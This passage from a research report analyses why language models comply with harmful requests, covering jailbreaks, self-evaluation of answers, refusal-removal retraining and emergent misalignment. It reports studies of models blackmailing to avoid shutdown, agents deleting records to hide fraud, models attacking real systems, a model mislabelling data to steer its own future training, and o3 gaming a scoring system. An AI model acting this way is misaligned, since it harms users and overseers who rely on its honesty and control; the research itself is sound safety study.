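Mao and colleagues also rewrote traces for training. One version of their method kept the part that identified the risk and replaced only the later analysis and plan. After Qwen3 32B was trained on these traces, its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%. The method was not designed to improve the model's ability to notice risks, so most of the gain probably came from changing what the model did after noticing them.

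### When an excuse causes the misreading

Suppose a model recognizes that a request is dangerous, then persuades itself that the user is a student and answers because it now thinks the request is harmless. By then it has misread the request, but it might never have invented the student if it had not already been inclined to help. This report calls such a case an excuse-driven misreading.

In the toy model from earlier, with the weight *w* fixed at 1, the model refuses when *h* is greater than *b*.

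| Situation | Perceived harm *h* | Pull to comply *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| After mathematics training | 0.9 | 0.7 | Refuses |
| After mathematics training, with an excuse | 0.6 | 0.7 | Complies |
| Original model, with an excuse | 0.6 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Very strong pull, with or without an excuse | 0.6 or 0.9 | 1.0 | Complies |

In the third row, the misreading explains the answer, because the model would refuse if *h* returned to 0.9. But calling this purely a recognition failure would be misleading, since a model that was better at spotting harm might also become better at explaining it away. It isn't purely a priority failure either, because the model perceives less harm by the time it answers. In the last row, the excuse doesn't change the answer, which is a priority failure with a misleading trace.

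Two studies support the idea that a model's tendency towards an answer can lead it to invent a justification. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used rewards to train Llama 3 8B towards particular choices, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and produced more motivated reasoning, which justifies a conclusion chosen in advance. A model trained to prefer safe bets argued for safety when told to take risks, and a model trained to take risks did the reverse. In a test with harmful requests, a model argued in one reasoning trace that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

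Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then rewarded both the resulting models and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, both gave harmful answers at similar rates. But in 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the rules argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

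The original model complied about as often with far fewer excuses, so compliance in general can't have required them. The models that had learned the rules may have made excuses because they had a rule to get around. Reminding these models of their rules did not restore refusals, which suggests that the rewards had created a tendency closer to the last row of the table than to the third.

To identify an excuse-driven misreading, an experimenter must show that a fresh copy of the model reads the same evidence correctly when it has no task to complete, and that correcting the misreading changes what the original model does. Anthropic came close to running both tests in a 2026 investigation. Several Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises after a configuration error gave the models internet access. They had been instructed to attack a practice target, so this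 was not harmful compliance in the sense used here, but it raises a similar question about what the models believed.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the task seems to have biased the model's reading of the evidence. However, clearer evidence that the system was real did not change the model's behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief that it was in a simulation was therefore probably not why it continued for most of the attack.

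Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The model went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so its mistaken assumption does seem to have mattered. The two incidents therefore probably had different causes, even though both models interpreted the situation in a way that let them continue.

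### Answers that carry a warning

In the most common type in Mao and colleagues' results, the model adds a warning but still complies. This differs from an excuse-driven misreading because the model need not have concluded that the request is harmless. It may treat the remaining harm as acceptable once the user knows the risks, as a pharmacist might when selling a medicine that is dangerous in large doses. That would be the "different line" kind of priority failure.

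Mao and colleagues suggest that training had not taught the models clearly when to withhold an answer completely. This is plausible because a warning is often the right response to a moderately risky question. A model that had learned to warn about risks instead of refusing serious ones would handle those questions well, but it would also answer dangerous ones with only a warning.

An agent may also help with part of a fraud and refuse another part. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. Files on the laptop show a $35,000 payment from the company to the founder. The agent leaves the payment out of a reply to a worried investor, then deletes it from the records when the founder calls the entry outdated. But it refuses to rewrite board minutes to imply that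 the board approved the payment. It may have considered inventing an approval worse than deleting an entry, or it may have recognized the fraud only when asked to change the minutes.

Lynch and colleagues ask whether the model missed the harm or recognized it and proceeded. In one run, GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it saw that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. This shows that it could recognize the problem, but not that it did so in the first run. GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

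### Agents that state the objection and act

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* drew wide attention to models that name an ethical problem and then act anyway. It placed models in simulated dilemmas. In the best-known one, an agent facing shutdown can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair, and models from across the industry sometimes did so. No one asks the agent to blackmail anyone, so this is not harmful compliance, but it is still useful here because the motive often seems explicit in the reasoning traces.

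In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reran the blackmail scenario on four open reasoning models. In one type of sentence in the traces, the model acknowledged ethical considerations and overrode them, as in "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Taken at face value, such sentences describe a priority failure.

To test whether such sentences drove the decision, the team took 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail. From each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times, then compared continuations that contained that sentence's idea with ones in which it never reappeared. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing a threatening email, had a larger effect.

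Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly justifications added after the fact. That may be right, but the experiment shows only that stating the motive had little effect on the decision. A model could act to preserve itself without writing that down. Whatever led the models to ignore the ethical problem, they had noticed it in some traces.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later traced the behaviour to gaps in training. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, with none of the tools an agent uses. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

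Training that model on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. The score is weak evidence of how the earliest of these models behave in other situations, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

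### Whether the trace reveals what drives the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and many traces are not faithful. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that change their answers when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, then give logical-sounding reasons that don't mention the order. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which the model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason. If that happened with a harmful request, the model would have decided to comply before it wrote the excuse in the trace, so the excuse could not explain the decision.

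Reasoning models may be more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses an earlier study that found three of them substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study tested only one kind of hint.

Something in the prompt can affect a model's answer through its reasoning trace even if the trace never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps of the reasoning. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often when it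 had a hint.

A tendency to comply could act in the same way, making a model slightly more likely to accept an innocent explanation without questioning it. The reasoning trace might then never state a decision to ignore the harm. Howe and Carroll point out that even a perfectly faithful trace can mislead if the reasoning it records was motivated from the start.

Reading reasoning traces too literally can lead to unsupported conclusions, as Anthropic found in its own investigation. In July 2026, the company said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that explanation after rerunning the models with altered evidence and examining their activations, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

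When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts or ethical concerns into the blackmail traces, they usually had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point worked much better, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. So when a handwritten safety reminder fails, as the one Qin and colleagues added to villain role-plays did, the model's own reasoning about safety might still have made a difference.

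Sometimes the stated reason does matter. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers also told the models that examples with this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. In some traces, Claude wrote that the AI had not complied, then argued that an honest label would train future models to obey harmful orders.

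The team then reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals. Opus 4.8's errors fell to 3.3%, which is good evidence that the consequence named in the traces had influenced its choice. Claude Mythos Preview's errors fell from 85.6% to 16.7% with the same change, but were still 27.8% with no consequence in the prompt. The researchers found no mention of future training in the errors they inspected from prompts without a stated consequence. The usual reasoning in those errors was that refusing a bad instruction counted as following a higher one.

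## Whether models judge their own jailbroken answers harmful when asked

An experimenter can ask a model whether its answer is harmful instead of interpreting its reasoning trace. Suppose a model has written a scene in which a master thief explains how to shoplift. The experimenter can ask about the scene in the same conversation, where the request for a novel is still in context, or paste it into a new conversation and ask there. A "yes" does not prove that the model recognized the harm while writing the scene.

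### Finished answers in a fresh conversation

In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), Phute, Helbling and colleagues proposed this kind of self-check as a safety filter. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They showed each answer, without the prompt that produced it, to a new instance of a model and asked whether the text was harmful. The table shows how each model judged its own answers.

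| Model | Position of the question | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before the text | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | After the text | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Before the text | 96% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | After the text | 98% | 9% |

Both models rarely failed to flag harmful answers, but Llama's verdicts depended heavily on whether the question about harm came before or after the answer. When the question came first, Llama flagged even steps for opening a spreadsheet. A high rate of "yes" on harmful answers is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for harmless ones.

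The new instance saw only the text the jailbreak produced, not the jailbreak itself, so its judgment doesn't show that models "know they are being tricked", as the paper's subtitle claims. Phute and colleagues had also hand-picked Llama's harmful answers for being explicitly harmful, including one that opens by announcing step-by-step instructions for making explosives. The experiment shows that a model can recognize such text as harmful when asked, but not that it knows about the harm while writing.

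*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) noted that this early work had not tested many models thoroughly on attacked inputs. In its own tests, models identified both attacked requests and the resulting answers with high accuracy, even with adversarial suffixes that made specialized safety classifiers fail. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) had models judge their own text every 32 tokens as they wrote it, and even a base model separated harmful from harmless text reasonably well.

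A model's judgements of its own answers can also be good enough to train it. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B judge both the request and their own answer. A model earned 1 point if it judged the request harmful and its answer safe, and lost 1 point if it judged both harmful. After training, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 34% to 0% in Llama and from 81% to 0% in Qwen, according to a separate GPT-based grader. Models that called all their answers safe would never have been penalized for harmful ones, so these models must have detected at least some of the harm.

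### Automated judges

Many safety studies use language models to grade other models' answers. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) measured how well this works. It started with 37 models and compared their verdicts with one person's labels on 534 items, most of which concerned harmful or otherwise undesirable content. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

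In "Self-Assessment", one of Biskupski and Kleber's five prompts, the judge writes its own answer to the user's question, compares the other model's answer with it, and checks its reasoning before giving a verdict. Despite the prompt's name, the judge does not assess its own jailbroken answer. They dropped this prompt after the first round because it was generally less accurate and less consistent than prompts with detailed criteria or worked examples.

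Six models were also asked to review their own verdicts. Nearly every combination of model and prompt scored worse after the review, though GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.01. A model's second verdict is therefore not necessarily better than its first. Some models, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to judge harmful material. Experimenters running a self-audit should record such refusals separately, because declining to judge an answer is different from calling it harmless.

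Only 34 of the 534 items were jailbreak attempts. GPT-4o produced some of these answers and also served as a judge, but the overall scores mix them with answers from other models. The study is therefore better evidence that models can recognize harm in finished text than that they can recognize it in their own answers.

### The same answer in the same conversation

Models judge their own work more leniently when the conversation presents it as something they have just done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models on code, computer-use actions and essays. At baseline, the user presents an action in a fresh conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the other conditions, the model rates the action in the same response that produced it, or in its next turn.

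Researchers planted comments in software files telling a model to write insecure code. When the model obeyed, they asked it whether to approve the code. In one setting, it was five times more likely to approve the code when the code appeared as its own earlier work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after carrying out the leak. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

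Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code had little effect, typically changing the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the code, and in the coding tests it often disappeared when another model had written it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something acts as a commitment that distorts later judgement. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

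These experiments did not cover jailbroken chat answers, where the bias could be larger or smaller. But they show that a model can give opposite verdicts on identical content depending on whether it is asked in a fresh conversation or in a follow-up question. They also fit with *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, which found that judge models showed no strong tendency to judge answers from their own model family more leniently. Graders normally read answers as outside material, the condition in which Khullar and colleagues found little bias.

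### Models that rate their own character

A broader self-audit is to ask a model what it is like in general. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, retrained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The team then retrained the models on correct trivia or secure code to reverse the misalignment.

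At each stage, they scored the most harmful of 10 answers to each of 320 provocative questions, and asked the model to rate itself on scales such as harmless to harmful. Some of the self-rating questions were indirect. For instance, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, and its choice of language stood for a trait.

On scales from 0 to 1, the wrong-trivia models averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and 0.62 for their self-ratings, while the original models scored close to zero on both. Training the wrong-trivia models again on correct trivia reduced the averages to 0.43 and 0.14. Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the self-ratings clearly contained information about behaviour. However, the second round of training lowered the self-ratings more than it lowered harmfulness. The two smaller models in particular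 still gave many harmful answers while rating themselves as much safer.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that how well a model's description of itself matches its behaviour depends on its training data. They retrained Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material and asked each version which fitted it better, a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI.

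| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10 tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also had to pick their own answer out of a pair. The version trained on risky financial advice correctly identified 99% of its very harmful answers. The version trained on insecure code identified only 14% of its very harmful answers but 97% of its mild ones. Its errors followed a pattern, as though it were describing how it behaved before that training.

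Even when a model rates itself accurately, it may not be drawing on knowledge of what it was doing. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model trained to act like a malicious character could call itself malicious because the character would say so. Either way, a rating of the model's general character is little evidence of whether it recognized the harm in a particular answer.

The models also scored the harmfulness of individual answers, first before writing them and then after seeing them. All the models scored their harmful answers too low and their harmless ones too high, and seeing the answer made the scores only modestly more accurate. A model that was unsure and guessed near the middle of the scale would make the same errors, and the models also made them when rating other models' answers, so the low scores for harmful answers may not reflect leniency towards harm.

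### Cheating that a model disowns

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an analogous case, involving cheating on tasks rather than harmful compliance. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, instead of doing the calculation itself. The program also disabled a step needed to measure its running time properly.

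When METR then asked o3 whether the plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all 10 times. METR concludes that the models understand what users want but seem misaligned with those goals. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating matched the user's intention. METR acknowledges that a model might see such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

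o3's later "no" is suggestive, but the question itself hints that something might be wrong. Its behavior during the tasks provides other evidence. A comment in its code openly described returning the precomputed answer, so o3 represented how the trick worked, though not necessarily that the user would object. On another task, explicitly telling o3 not to cheat hardly reduced the cheating, which is difficult to explain if it had merely misunderstood what the user wanted.

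### Why neither answer settles what the model recognized

When a model judges its own jailbroken answer harmful, it may be relying on information it did not have when it began writing. A jailbreak prompt can hide its request in a story or a programming exercise, while the finished answer sets out the dangerous steps in order. If the experimenter moves the answer to a new conversation, the framing that might have misled the model is also gone. Asking about harm may also prompt the model to notice it, as with questions about requests.

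Bayes' rule shows how little a "yes" may be worth. Suppose there is an even chance that a model recognized the harm while answering. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it later says "yes" 98% of the time if it had recognized the harm and 90% of the time if it had not, because finished answers are easy to judge. A "yes" then raises the probability of recognition from 50% only to

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.90} \approx 52\%$$

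With the same numbers, a "no" is much more informative. It lowers the probability that the model recognized the harm to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. But this assumes the model reports its judgement without bias. If it tends to defend what it has written, it might answer "no" 30% of the time after recognizing the harm and 35% of the time after missing it. A "no" would then leave the probability at about 46%.

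Besides the work of Khullar and colleagues, there is some evidence that models favor their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong and another was right. That study concerned factual and reasoning errors, so the bias might be weaker when models judge harm.

A model can also answer "no" because the frame that produced its answer still affects it. If a user has told it to play a villain, it may answer the question about harm as the villain. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a related case in which earlier material had manipulated a model's preferences. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to check its own response raised the share of affected responses from 70% to 80%. In the study's main comparison, self-checking left the share at 75%, while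 separating the contexts reduced it to 50%.

Long conversations may strengthen the effect. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that initially refused became much more likely to comply as a user persisted, and suggests that their earlier answers reinforced later ones. For example, a model that has helped with five steps of a fraud may judge the sixth by comparing it with those five.

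A model may also judge its answer harmless because it has a different standard for harm. In *Unpredictable Safety*, models' willingness to help with harms they had identified varied greatly by subject, so experimenters should report self-audits by subject.

### Asking before and after, inside and outside the frame

A better experiment would ask the model about the same case four times, twice before it answers and twice after. In each pair, one question would come inside the jailbreak conversation and the other in a fresh conversation, where the user quotes the same material and asks for an outside opinion.

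Existing studies cover parts of this design. Weckauff and colleagues asked models for a judgement before and after they answered, and Khullar and colleagues compared judgements made inside and outside the conversation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's judgement as an observer with its action as an agent in a matched scenario. The *SDGO* experiments cover the question asked outside the conversation, before the answer. Qwen2.5 72B judged all 500 nested jailbreak prompts harmful but resisted only 21% of them.

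Each question should go to a separate copy of the model, because an early question could change the answer that follows. The outside version should quote the full jailbreak prompt and, when the question comes after the answer, the answer too. Otherwise the two versions would differ in the information given as well as in the model's role. The experimenter also needs matched harmless cases to measure false alarms, and neutral answer labels to avoid the bias towards "No" that complicated the reply inversion test.

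The table gives invented results for 100 harmful answers. Each number is how many of the 100 cases the model judges harmful. In this example, the model flags only 5 of 100 matched harmless cases at every point.

| Pattern | Before, inside | Before, outside | After, inside | After, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful throughout | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Harmful only outside | 10 | 90 | 15 | 95 |
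| Harmful only after the answer | 10 | 15 | 85 | 95 |
| Denied only after answering, inside | 90 | 95 | 20 | 95 |
| Rarely harmful | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

If the model judges the case harmful throughout, a simple misreading is unlikely, and the main remaining explanations are priority failure and transmission failure. However, the model might recognize the harm only when asked.

If the model judges its answer harmful only when asked outside the frame, the frame probably kept it from recognizing the harm. But a model playing a villain might call the answer harmless because the villain would. The experimenter could ask a factual question inside the frame, such as whether the method would work in a real shop. A correct answer would suggest that the model had kept track of reality and called the answer harmless only as part of the role.

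If a model's judgement changes to "harmful" only after it has answered, this points to a failure to recognize the harm at the start, since neither the frame nor the model's role explains why it missed the harm in the request. The ordinary test asks only afterwards, so it would give 85 or 95 and wrongly suggest that the model had recognized the harm before answering.

The fourth pattern would make the ordinary test misleading in the opposite way. Asking only in the same conversation would suggest that the model had failed to recognize the harm in 80 cases, although it could recognize the harm in 90 before it answered. Its later denials would look like attempts to defend its own answers.

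If a model rarely judges a case harmful in any setting, it may lack the relevant knowledge or have a different threshold for harm. Asking it whether the text would help someone steal could distinguish between these explanations. A model that answers yes but still rates the text acceptable has the relevant knowledge.

The first pattern needs one more test, because a copy of the model that judges a request may process it differently from a copy that answers it. The experimenter can let the copies that labeled the request harmful inside the frame then answer it. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that some retrained models comply with requests that they also rate as clear violations, but a model that did both in one conversation would be stronger evidence.

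Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copies that are not questioned give harmful answers 80% of the time. If copies that have just written "harmful" still do so 75% of the time, priority failure is the best explanation, because the judgement is now in the text the model is continuing. If the rate falls to 10%, the model may not have been considering the harm before, the signal may not have been reaching the decision, or the question may have worked as a safety reminder. A third group of copies should first answer an unrelated question of the same length, since Weng and colleagues found that even a reminder to be helpful disrupted some attacks. If that group still gives harmful answers 78% of the time, most of the fall comes from making the model judge the harm rather than from the interruption.

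## Models retrained to comply with harmful requests

Jailbreaks change the text a model reads, so any jailbreak might have hidden the harm from the model. Retraining avoids this problem. An experimenter can take a model that refuses to explain shoplifting, train a copy until it explains shoplifting to anyone who asks, and give both versions the same plain question. The question contains no story, persona or code, so any difference in their answers must come from the models. The experimenter can also ask each version whether the question is harmful, to see whether the retrained copy can still recognize the harm.

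Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal largely survived such retraining. Other comparisons suggest that this depends on the kind of retraining.

### Imitation, reward and removal

*Behind Harmful Compliance*, by Kabir and Tiganj, compares three ways of undoing safety training in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Imitation training teaches the model to reproduce harmful answers to harmful requests. Reward training supplies only the requests. The model writes its own answers, another model scores how badly each one violates a safety policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal removal edits the model's weights, without training on answers, so that they can no longer add to the direction in its activations associated with refusal.

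GPT-4o mini gave all the altered models harmfulness scores close to the maximum of 5 on plain requests. Kabir and Tiganj also measured how often each version complied with another mixture of harmful requests, and there the models differed more.

| Version | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 23% |
| Imitation-trained | 67% | 46% |
| Reward-trained | 74% | 81% |
| Refusal removed | 69% | 78% |

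The altered Qwen models behaved fairly similarly, but the imitation-trained Llama complied much less than the other altered Llamas. Imitation training also reduced this Llama's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, and the model solved none of the programming problems. The imitation-trained Qwen's mathematics score fell much less, from 83.8% to 74.6%. Reward training barely changed either model's mathematics score.

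### Judging the requests they answer

Kabir and Tiganj also had the models audit harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated how clearly a request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. Each rating corresponded to a letter, and the experimenters read the probability the model gave each letter, so a model couldn't fail just by writing its answer in the wrong format.

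The reward-trained models answered these kinds of request when asked directly, but they rated them about as severely as the original models did, so they could still recognize harm. The imitation-trained models largely lost this ability in both model families. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on Llama's ratings but lowered Qwen's somewhat. That direction came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it may have carried some information about harm as well as refusal.

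The imitation-trained Llama's loss of judgement is hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer do simple arithmetic might fail at any kind of question. Qwen's loss is better evidence, though its score for following instructions also fell, from 68.9% to 24.9%. Every request in the audit was harmful, so these ratings don't show whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

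It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from imitation itself. The two kinds of training used different numbers of updates, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 100 times higher for imitation. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that this could explain some of the damage. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and both models are small.

Asking the altered models about themselves was less informative than asking them about requests. Most of the altered Qwen models described themselves as no more willing than a typical assistant to help with harmful requests. The reward-trained Llama described itself as more willing, but so did the original Llama, which usually refused such requests.

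### Harm signals after retraining

Kabir and Tiganj's internal measurements broadly fit the audit results. Reward training changed the models' activations least, and the reward-trained models kept much more of their original activity along the refusal direction than the imitation-trained models did. Restoring this activity to its original level brought back refusal strongly in the models with refusal removed, partly in the reward-trained models, and not at all in the imitation-trained ones. A weakened refusal signal therefore seems to explain only part of the reward-trained models' compliance.

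Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, had found a similar contrast in Llama 2 7B. They trained one copy on harmful answers and another to adopt a new identity and introduce itself before answering. Harmfulness scores rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5 in both. They then applied probes fitted to the original model to the last token of the prompt in each copy. In the copy trained on harmful answers, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests well in the middle layers but much less well after about layer 19. In the copy with a new identity, they worked almost as well as in the original.

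The decline in the upper layers resembles transmission failure, because information about harm is present in earlier layers and then fades. But the last token of the prompt tends to reflect refusal, so the probes may have detected the loss of refusal instead. Retraining could also have moved the information to a direction that the old probes miss. The result for the new identity is easier to interpret, since the old probes still worked on a model that complied.

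The model that kept the signal was no easier to correct. When Leong and colleagues started its answers with words of refusal, it almost always went on to give harmful content. The copy trained on harmful answers also had trouble continuing a refusal, but the problem was less severe.

Separate evidence suggests that judging harm and producing harmful answers depend on different parts of a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that most supported harmful answers, about 0.001% of the total or less, and set them to zero. Jailbreaks then produced far less harmful help. The models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, though the team sometimes had to start the answer for them because the models refused even to discuss the danger. If the two abilities rely on largely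 different weights, training could plausibly change one and leave the other intact.

### Asking the model to reflect first

Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the judgement shown in the audit could still affect behaviour by adding a short instruction to harmful requests. The instruction told the model to think first about how dangerous the request was, whether refusing would be the safe response, and what harm an answer could do. The table gives average harmfulness on the scale from 1 to 5.

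| Model | Asked directly | Asked to reflect first | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reward-trained | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen, imitation-trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama, reward-trained | 5.00 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| Llama, imitation-trained | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works on reward-trained models because they still recognize harm, and that imitation-trained models barely respond because they don't. The Qwen results fit this account, but the Llama results don't, because the imitation-trained Llama's harmfulness score fell as much as the reward-trained Llama's and ended slightly lower. The extra instruction may have made the imitation-trained Llama more cautious, or may just have confused the model, since a confused answer would also get a low score.

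Even in Qwen, the success of reflection doesn't show that the model had failed to prioritize safety, because the instruction both reminds the model to be safe and makes it assess the request.

A failed reflection is also ambiguous, because models with nearly the same score can differ in how close they are to refusing. Suppose reflection in the toy model raises the weight on harm, *w*, from 1 to 1.5 and changes nothing else.

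| Retrained model | Perceived harm *h* | Pull to comply *b* | *w* × *h* before | *w* × *h* after | Result after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the harm, moderate pull | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.35 | Refuses |
| Sees the harm, strong pull | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | Complies |
| Sees little harm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Complies |

All of these models comply when asked directly. After reflection, the model with a strong tendency to comply still behaves like the one that recognizes little harm. The imitation-trained Qwen's weak response could therefore come from a stronger tendency to comply, and only the audit suggests that it had also lost its ability to judge harm.

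Reward training seems to have made the models more likely to comply with requests in general. When Kabir and Tiganj asked about things that don't exist, the original Qwen accepted the false premise 61% of the time and the reward-trained version 99%. In Llama, the rate rose from 16% to 97%. Reward-trained models also sometimes claimed to have taken actions they had no tools for. Giving less weight to harm would not cause these errors.

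But a general tendency to comply cannot be the whole explanation. Kabir and Tiganj trained the models further, rewarding them for admitting when they couldn't do something. Acceptance of false premises fell to 2% in Llama and 79% in Qwen. Compliance with harmful requests hardly changed in Qwen and fell only from 81% to 76% in Llama.

### A change of character

Some retrained models also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain this emergent misalignment as a change of character, meaning a lasting disposition that affects answers on many subjects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. In one version of the data, a model told to be evil wrote the answers. In another, the answers contained bad advice without any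 particular character.

The evil answers caused much more misbehaviour on other subjects than the bad advice, which caused almost none. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed after training on the evil answers but fell after training on the bad advice, so the misbehaviour did not come from a general loss of ability. The difference in misbehaviour is unsurprising, though, because the evil answers were written to be malicious and the bad advice was merely wrong.

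Su and colleagues also tested whether a new character made models easier to jailbreak, using prompts that suited each character. With an evil character, the jailbreak success rate rose from 1% to 76% in Llama and from 0% to 81% in Qwen. A character that confidently makes things up produced similar increases, from 0% to 72% in Llama and from 0% to 81% in Qwen. That character has no stated wish to hurt anyone, so malicious values don't seem necessary for a model to comply with harmful requests.

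The activation measurements in this study are only correlational, as Su and colleagues note. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering individual features linked to misaligned characters produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in ordinary models and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. But the new character may not be very stable or distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when playing different characters, and argues that such training can erode a model's ability to tell characters apart.

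A model whose character has changed could have different priorities, or it could judge harm differently. A model acting as a poisoner would recognize that a substance is dangerous and recommend it for that reason. A model acting as a conspiracy theorist might spread a hateful falsehood because it treats the claim as true and repeating it as acceptable. Su and colleagues did not test whether their models' judgement of harm had changed.

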